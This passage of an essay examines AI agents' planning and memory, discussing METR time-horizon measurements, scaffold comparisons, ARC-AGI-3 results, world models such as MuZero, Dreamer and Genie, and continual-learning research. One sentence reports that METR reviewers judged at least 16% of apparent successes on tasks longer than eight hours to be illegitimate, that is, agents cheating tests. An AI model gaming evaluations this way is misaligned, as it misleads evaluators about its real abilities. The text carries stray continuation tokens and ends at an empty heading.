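METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, because agents are often several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

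P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two figures make k equal to 2/3, and the formula then gives:

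| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a user can rely on the agent for a day's work.

The gap between the two horizons also suggests why agents fail. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours. The actual figure is 1.5 hours, which suggests that the agent fails some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. METR saw this with GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time. Such consistent failures look more like a missing skill than small errors adding up over a long plan, and it is not obvious that a planner would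 fix them.

### From five hours to a working week

Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. By March that forecast already looked too cautious, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

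METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. That rate is consistent with the reported working week, since 12 hours in February would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

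The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the newest models could already do most of them, and by May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but as Cotra had pointed out in March, the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured.

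In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

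Equal steps on METR's chart may also not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

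Cheating is also a problem on the longest tasks, which matter most here. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR looks for such runs and rescores them, but this makes a long time horizon laborious to establish, and errors can remain.

### One model in different scaffolds

METR found no statistically significant difference in the length of tasks that a model could complete with a more elaborate scaffold. If scaffolds supplied the planning, the more elaborate one should have let the same model complete longer tasks. METR tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. It resampled its results many times, and Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely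 changed its result.

METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Comparing several actions before each step, as Triframe does, may therefore have helped GPT-5, but it was not a general improvement. The commercial products were at a disadvantage in this test because their makers expect a person to check in on the work. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although no user was present. METR also ran Codex with the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had tuned for it.

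Programmers have found much the same on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from open-source software. The benchmark's creators wrote mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. In 2025 it solved about 65% of the faults with Claude Sonnet 4. The same scaffold solved about 22% with GPT-4o and 68% with Claude Opus 4, so changing only the model roughly tripled the score.

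Teams of agents are harder to judge because they usually use far more tokens than a single agent. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents comparable token budgets. A team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On a task that required a sequence of dependent steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

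METR counts a task as long only if it can't be easily divided. It regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system is closer to what it means by a long task, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Extra agents are therefore likely to help least on the tasks that best test long-range planning.

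Newer models may be better at directing other agents. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an agent that gave work to subagents, assessed what they produced, and stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one thread. This account comes from enthusiastic early users and includes no comparison at equal cost, but it suggests that the model now makes decisions that a scaffold's programmers would once have made.

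### Games without instructions

Researchers at Google DeepMind have cited two benchmarks from late 2024 as evidence that language models make poor decisions. One is BALROG, in which Paglieri and colleagues had models play six games, from simple errands in a grid to NetHack, a dungeon game that can take people years to master. The best models made about a third of the possible progress on average and less than 2% in NetHack. They also failed to use information they could give when asked. For example, they could explain that eating rotten food in NetHack is dangerous, but they ate it during play.

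LMAct, from Ruoss, Genewein and others at DeepMind, measured whether models could learn to act from examples of expert play, with up to 512 complete games or episodes in the context window. The tasks included tic-tac-toe, chess and crosswords. The models of that time rarely reached the expert's level, and adding more examples often made little difference.

In August 2025, Google and the data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where models play one another without help from a chess engine. In the first chess tournament, Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost all four of its games to OpenAI's o3 because it could not produce a legal move. The tournament ranked the models only against each other, so it did not show that any of them played well. In a podcast that Google published soon afterwards, Hassabis discussed the arena as a benchmark for progress toward AGI.

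ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to testing action in an unfamiliar setting. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions, so a player must experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two harnesses, which is what testers call the scaffolds used in evaluations. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

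| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the Provider Adapter by December 2026. The winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, and anyone can download it and run it offline.

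These results seem to contradict METR's finding that scaffolds matter little. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) goes too far in attributing the near-perfect score to the software around Astra. As ARC Prize describes it, the better harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning but does not search for moves or rate positions. In the Standard harness, Astra has to rebuild much of its understanding of the game from brief notes, which would explain why extra effort raises its score so much there and hardly at all in the better harness.

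OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but with these settings Sol solved all six. On this evidence, scaffolds mostly contribute memory. METR's scaffolds already kept a running record of the work, which may be why more elaborate ones added little.

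Astra also wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. This text served as a world model for planning, which its scaffold lacked. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of pure language models, had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" but said it was not known how robust the ability was.

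### Why success in software may not carry over

ARC-AGI-3 weakens the suspicion that agents succeed only in settings they know from training. But its games, like programming tasks, end in a definite success or failure, so it doesn't answer Patel's question about tasks with no clear win. For example, when a researcher chooses a new direction, nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

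METR's original tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and also did worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. Agents also lack the unwritten knowledge that an employee has about a project. METR's human testers lacked it too, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than an experienced colleague's.

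A very large job can still suit an agent if the goal is clear. Genewein and colleagues mention that agents converted Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The old version showed what the new one had to do, so the agents could compare the two at every stage.

Work without such a target has gone less well. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

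Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The gap looks even larger inside the AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success on real work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for models of similar ability. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam derived the METR-style horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

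These shortfalls could come from poor planning, but also from missing context or an inability to tell good work from bad. More search would not fix the last problem, because the search would need a value function that identifies good results, as with mathematical conjectures.

### A planning layer or plumbing

Someone who believes the forecast has come true can argue that the scaffold is the addition it predicted. Hassabis wanted mechanisms that use a language model to make concrete plans and achieve goals in the world, and a coding agent does that with a to-do list, tools and subagents. Without the loop, the model can't complete the shop owner's task. The Astra results show how much a good scaffold can matter even for a very strong model.

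Others think the scaffold only carries text between the model and its tools, while the model decides what to try, when to delegate and when to stop. The comparisons favour this view. A scaffold of a hundred lines of code was enough for strong results on real software faults, METR's more elaborate scaffolds brought no consistent gain, and the harness that greatly improved Astra's score contained no planner. But the scaffold also stores the model's earlier reasoning, and a model that loses that reasoning plans much worse.

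Hassabis does not seem to think that scaffolds have given language models the long-term planning they lack. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (January 2026), Kantrowitz asked him whether the scaffolding around language models was a set of tricks that hid a limitation. Hassabis answered that AGI still needed better long-term reasoning and planning, among other things. He said current systems could make short-term plans, but not the kind people make when they spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. Agents have since gone from tasks of a few hours to tasks of about a week, which is a large advance but still much shorter than the timescale he described.

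## World models, memory and learning after training

Hassabis thinks AI systems need better models of the world before they can plan over years. He told Kantrowitz that a robot should be "able to imagine many trajectories" from its current situation and find one that completes its task. Search alone cannot do this, because a search program needs a model to predict where each action would lead. Search also doesn't provide memory, so its results are lost unless another part of the system stores them.

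### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn what its actions do. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). It has three learned functions:

| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
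| Representation | The observations so far, such as recent screens of a video game | A hidden state, which is a list of numbers |
| Dynamics | A hidden state and an action | The next hidden state and the reward for the action |
| Prediction | A hidden state | A policy and a value |

MuZero applies the representation function once, to the current situation. It then runs much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but uses the dynamics function instead of the game's rules to move from one state to the next. The prediction function suggests moves and evaluates the states they lead to.

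To train these functions, MuZero takes a moment from a past game and feeds the next five recorded actions through the dynamics function. At each step k it compares three predictions with what it knows from the recorded game, and adjusts all three functions together to reduce

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ]

plus a small penalty on large weights. Each ℓ measures an error. The predicted reward r should match the actual reward u, and the predicted value v should match the result z. In board games, z is the final outcome. In Atari video games, it is the rewards of the next ten steps plus an estimate of the rest. The policy p should match π, the shares of visits that the search gave to each move.

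This formula doesn't compare the hidden state with the actual board or screen, so MuZero can ignore anything that doesn't affect its score, such as the clouds in a racing game. This is efficient, but it ties the model to one goal, and an agent that later had to photograph the clouds would need a new model.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. Longer searches made it much stronger at Go, but in the Atari games the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it followed its policy without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that its Atari model was less accurate than its Go model, and that the policy had already learned much of what the search could add.

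A learned model is most likely to be wrong about actions the agent rarely takes. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model became unreliable when used to evaluate behaviour unlike that in its training data. This is a serious weakness for a planner, which has to evaluate unusual actions to find any that are better than the ones it usually takes. MuZero's policy partly hides the problem by steering the search towards familiar moves.

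### Dreamer: practising in imagination

An agent can also use a world model to practise before it acts. Agents in the Dreamer family train a policy on futures that the model generates, then act from that policy without searching.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. A transformer first learned to predict how the screen would change after each mouse and keyboard action. The researchers then added parts that predict actions and rewards, and improved the agent's policy by reinforcement learning inside the model.

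The main test was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. In 1,000 one-hour episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed to mine diamonds, 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images, made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time after training on the relevant parts of the same recordings. Practising in imagination also worked better than imitation alone, and the advantage was larger for harder items.

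Dreamer 4 followed a long plan that people had supplied, rather than working out the route to the diamond itself. During the test, the researchers prompted it with one intermediate task after another, such as gathering a material or making a tool, and the agent carried out each one.

An earlier version learned by playing the game itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of that agent found at least one diamond during training, but even after 100 million steps only 0.4% of episodes produced one. The figures show that both agents were still unreliable, but they do not measure progress between the two because the agents played under different conditions.

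A more encouraging result is that the model needed recorded actions for only some of its training videos. Videos of people doing things are plentiful, but few come with a record of the exact actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 hours of the recordings, the model's predictions kept 85% or 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on how image accuracy was measured. The model could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in videos without recorded actions.

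Meta's V-JEPA 2 comes closer to what Hassabis described, because it uses its world model to compare possible outcomes before it acts. Assran and colleagues presented it in June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta. The system predicts the results of many possible movements of a robot arm, picks those that bring it closest to a picture of the goal, tries variations on them, and carries out the best. It then observes the result and repeats the process. After training on 62 hours of robot video, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. It considered only very short movements. As in Dreamer 4, the learned model covered the next few seconds and people provided the sequence of stages, in this case as pictures of the intermediate goals.

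### Genie and SIMA

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate an interactive world from a description or picture, and continue it as a user or agent acts. Google's *Project Genie* contrasts these models with the laboratory's earlier agents for particular environments like chess and Go. Unlike MuZero's model, Genie 3 is independent of any goal, so it can serve many tasks. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google's explanation that Genie 3 has no information about an agent's goal and only simulates the results of the agent's actions.

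*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner, Cordell and colleagues, 2025), by a large team that includes Hassabis and Legg, describes an agent that acts in such worlds. The agent is a small Gemini model trained to play video games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. It succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA in games it had trained on, and came close to human performance. In Minecraft, which it had never trained on, it completed some tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

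Without this extra training, the small version of Gemini succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Knowing about a game was not enough to play it well. But the tests required hand-eye coordination as well as prediction, so the low scores do not show that Gemini failed to understand what its actions would do.

SIMA 2 practises in worlds generated by Genie 3, but it doesn't try out several plans in Genie 3 before choosing one. One Gemini model sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the videos, which become training data. After practising in generated cities, SIMA 2 also did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to an object, and the researchers say SIMA 2 still has difficulty with very long tasks.

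Genie's next version came out in October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced more advanced physics and steering by Gemini models. In a robotics demonstration on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This is a useful way to produce training material, but it is a weak test of the plan, because the simulator may simply depict the steps it is given, and a planner needs one that will show a bad plan failing.

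Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects can change or drift as the simulation continues. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, two members of the Genie team compared world models with the language models of 2021. They mainly had robotics and disaster simulation in mind, and both uses suit a model that predicts physical events over short periods.

A longer simulation would not be enough for Hassabis's example of studying for four years to get a better job in ten. A person planning a degree reasons about examinations, money and employers, and leaves out nearly everything a camera would record, such as each walk to the library. For a plan like that, a model that predicts events in words may be more useful than one that predicts images.

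### Language models as world models

Early tests of language models in this role were discouraging. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-4 the state of a text game, its rules and an action, and asked for the next state. When the state was supposed to change, GPT-4 predicted the new one correctly at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, a ten-step simulation would be entirely correct 0.6% of the time.

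Good predictions of ordinary behaviour can also hide a bad model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York. The networks almost always gave legal turns, but the street maps implied by their answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced detours at 1% of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Like MuZero, it had trouble in unfamiliar situations. These networks were small and had no other training, so the result is more useful as a warning about what to test than as a measure of today's language models.

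The planning results of 2025 and 2026 are much better evidence about recent models. To produce a valid plan of 1,729 actions in the lift domain, GPT-5 had to keep track of a changing state without a simulator. If a model makes errors at a constant rate, it must get about 99.96% of actions right to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. The plan repeated a simple pattern, which made the task easier, but a model as inaccurate as GPT-4 could not have produced it. GPT-6 Astra went further in ARC-AGI-3, where it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down.

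Language models can also use their predictions to choose actions on real websites, where trying an action might mean buying something. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe what would probably happen after each of several possible clicks, rate the outcomes and choose the best click. This raised its success rate on a set of web tasks from 17.6% to 23.6%. A tree search that actually visited the pages reached 26.2%. Predicting the outcomes therefore gave much of the improvement that visiting the pages did, even with a model that now looks weak.

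Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned to predict its environment, whether or not its designers gave it a separate model. The proof also shows how to extract those predictions from the agent's choices. For example, an agent might choose between betting that a door will open at most k times in 100 pushes and betting that it will open more often. Researchers can estimate how likely the agent thinks the door is to open from the value of k at which it changes its bet. Longer goals allow a more precise estimate.

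The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, and it does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate goals. It also does not specify how the agent chooses its actions. Still, it weakens the case for treating a world model as a separate part that developers must add, because agents must be acquiring one as they succeed at longer and more varied tasks.

A language model can now build its own simulator for physical tasks. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Argon controls a four-legged robot that has to throw away drink cans in a pedal bin. It first builds a copy of the bin in the physics program MuJoCo and practises balancing on three legs there, then steps on the real pedal. This closely resembles Hassabis's idea of trying out an action in imagination. But Rao presents the robot tasks as demonstrations, without success rates, and MuJoCo's programmers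 had already supplied the laws of motion.

The evidence so far supports Hassabis's claim that world models are useful more than his claim that they require a new kind of model. In written and programmable settings, strong language models already predict the effects of actions well enough for long plans. In the physical world, the measured successes last seconds or minutes and depend on extra training or a simulator. Hassabis still considered text and code too narrow in June 2026. iFeng's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports that he doubted a system could reach AGI by improving itself through them alone, and that he described human imagination as a physics simulator.

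### The missing hippocampus

Hassabis's interest in imagination began with memory, and he studied both in the doctoral research that Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss. In a study published in 2007, he and his colleagues asked five people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach. Four of them described fragments that did not form a coherent scene. The hippocampus, which stores particular experiences, also seemed to help assemble them into possible futures.

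In Legg's comparison, language models lack this region because they have nothing between the quick context window and the slowly trained weights. Legg told Patel that neither could easily fill this gap because learning a specific fact at once and extracting general patterns over a lifetime are different, conflicting optimization problems. A network that changes its weights a lot after one event may damage what it has learned from millions of others, but one that changes them only slightly will need to see the event many times.

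Neuroscientists had proposed a similar explanation for the brain's two systems in 1995. They suggested that the hippocampus records an experience quickly and replays it to the cortex, which absorbs it gradually among many others. Legg accepted that one system might do both jobs, but thought the jobs were different enough for separate mechanisms to make sense.

### Longer contexts, retrieval and notes

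Developers have mostly worked around the gap. The simplest approach is to enlarge the context window. In February 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, and in tests it found more than 99% of the facts hidden in texts of up to 10 million tokens. It could also learn from what it read. Given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, it translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

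A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Hassabis wants an assistant that remembers a hundred conversations back, and those would fit in a million-token window if each took up 2,000 tokens. But the same window holds only about an hour of video at Gemini 1.5's rate. SIMA 2, which has to react quickly, uses a much smaller window, so its memory is short.

A model doesn't always use the information in its context window. The questions in the benchmark NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) share few words with the passage containing the answer, so a model has to connect the two by meaning and can't rely on matching words. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 other models' scores fell by more than half. Newer models are likely to do better.

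Retrieval keeps information outside the model and copies relevant pieces into the context when a question comes in. Like episodic memory, it can store an event immediately and recall it much later. But the software has to select the relevant pieces before the model sees them, so a search for "birthday cake" may miss a note that a customer is allergic to nuts.

LongMemEval (Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with questions about long conversation histories, including questions about facts that changed and questions whose answers depend on several sessions. Commercial assistants and long-context models were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember the history than when they received only the relevant parts.

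Agents can also write their own notes. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Claude a tool for keeping files outside the context window and a way to clear old material from the window. Together they improved Claude's results on an internal test of long research tasks by 39%, while clearing alone improved them by 29%. Some experiments with SIMA 2 used a similar method, in which Gemini Pro watched the recent video, gave SIMA 2 instructions, and wrote itself a summary to read next time.

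Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a better context window would store only what was important, as the brain does. He called Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, "baby steps" towards personalization. He wanted the experience to change the model itself.

### Networks that update while running

Researchers at Google have built networks closer to Legg's prediction. Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni presented in *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* (2024), combines ordinary attention over recent text with a small network that serves as longer-term memory. The memory's weights keep changing as the model reads. For each token, Titans produces a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers that act like a label and the information filed under it. The memory M should return v when given k, so its error is

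ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The memory then updates its weights:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ  
Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ shows how the weights must change to reduce the error. It is large when the new information is surprising, so surprising tokens change the memory more. The term S carries some of the surprise over to the following tokens, so the memory can also record what happened just after an unexpected event. The factor α controls forgetting, and the network learns to set α, η and θ for each token.

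Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans worked with contexts of more than two million tokens. Titans outperformed GPT-4 on a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long documents, although the largest Titans model had only 760 million parameters.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn, Zhong and Mirrokni, extended the idea from two speeds of learning to many. Their model, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different intervals, so some respond to the latest text and others preserve older patterns. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 57.2% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 52.3% for a standard transformer. The gain over Titans is small, and these tests measure general ability more than lasting memory.

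*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon and colleagues, December 2025) describes another design, which continues to train part of the network on the text it is reading. A version with 3 billion parameters predicted text as well as a transformer with full attention as the context grew, and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at retrieving an exact detail from far back, because compressing the text keeps the gist but loses particulars such as names.

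These networks support Legg's view that memory at an intermediate speed is possible and useful. They do not yet provide the memory he described, because in the main experiments they used their updated weights for only a single long document or sequence. To remember somebody's name the next day, a system would have to keep the changes after the conversation ended and combine them with everything else it learned.

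### Why new learning erases old

Keeping such changes can make a network forget what it learned earlier, even if it has only two weights. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1) with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now gets the new input right, but its answer for (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

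The network could have stored both facts, since weights of 3 and −1 answer both questions correctly, but nothing in the new example could change w₂. Mixing old examples into the training would solve the problem here, and it is the usual remedy in large models. However, it takes a lot of computation when there is much to preserve, and a company may no longer have the old data.

SIMA 2 shows how much can be lost even with this remedy. Bolton and colleagues mixed Gemini's original kind of training data with the recordings of gameplay, then compared SIMA 2's scores with those of the Gemini model they had started from:

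| Test | Relative change after imitating gameplay | Relative change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The researchers consider these losses modest, and they are small compared with the near-total loss of conversational ability that others have seen after training on actions alone. But an assistant that lost a sixth of its mathematical ability each time it learned a new job would soon be useless.

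Smaller experiments have greatly reduced forgetting by limiting which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues used a model that has a large table of memory slots and consults only a few of them for each token. They updated only the slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts equally well in each case.

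Another approach is to have the model learn from its own outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation when both reach the same performance on a new task. A model that learns from its own attempts tends to find a solution close to what it already does. In January 2026, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* extended this approach to tasks with examples but no reward. One copy of the model is given an example in its context and teaches another copy that is not given the example. With this method, one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

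A model can also learn from training data it writes itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to rewrite a passage as study material and then update its weights on that material. It correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the original text. But when it trained on passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

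### Whether anyone has solved it

Hassabis said in January 2026 that a technique for making lasting changes to a model from its experience had "not been cracked yet". He was then chief executive, and left that post in August according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026). He pointed to AlphaZero, which had improved on its own knowledge, and hoped to combine its methods with large models, but he acknowledged that games are much easier than the real world. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he again named continual learning as a gap at a summit in New Delhi in February.

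The experiments since 2025 make the problem look more tractable, but they involve a few skills or a limited set of facts. None shows a leading model learning from its work for months without losing other abilities or needing an engineer to select the data. SIMA 2 comes close in one respect, because its practice loop sets and scores its own tasks, but the researchers trained it in rounds.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about the technical problem but less optimistic about language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The published evidence for that algorithm mainly concerns a different failure, in which ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Sutton and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in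 2024 that, in one series of image tasks, such networks' accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevents this by regularly resetting a few little-used units. This result does not establish Sutton's claim, because a network that can always learn something new may still forget what it learned before. Sutton also has a company, Oak Lab, built around agents that learn from experience.

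### The case for notes instead

Continual learning is unsolved, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that broad training, together with learning inside a long context window, might be enough for most of what people want from AI without it. He also thought continual learning might be solved within a year or two.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for this view, because it learned each game without changes to its weights. Users can also read, correct or delete notes. It would be much harder to remove something false or private that a model had learned by changing its weights. Notes also let a company serve millions of people with one set of weights.

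Patel had argued the other side in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and then leaves written instructions for the next. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. He thought that much of what makes an employee valuable also builds up through practice and small corrections.

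SIMA 2's results fit his argument, since training gave Gemini a skill that careful prompts could not. People learn such skills quickly. When Bolton and colleagues tested newcomers to the games, they had to use each person's first attempts, because after two or three tasks a player had learned how the game worked.

Whether notes are enough probably depends on the job. They work well for facts, decisions and rules that somebody can state, which covers a large part of office work and programming. Skills that are hard to put into words are poorly suited to notes, as is experience whose importance becomes clear only later. Companies can retrain a model every few months to add new skills for everyone, but this will not teach it what one user explained over the past week.

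## How the forecasters revised their claims

In 2023, Hassabis usually listed planning first among the things language models lacked. By January 2026 he listed continual learning first and planning last, and by October 2026 he expected AGI within two or three years. His list may have changed because the models made real progress, or it may be so flexible that no result could contradict it.

### From planning to continual learning

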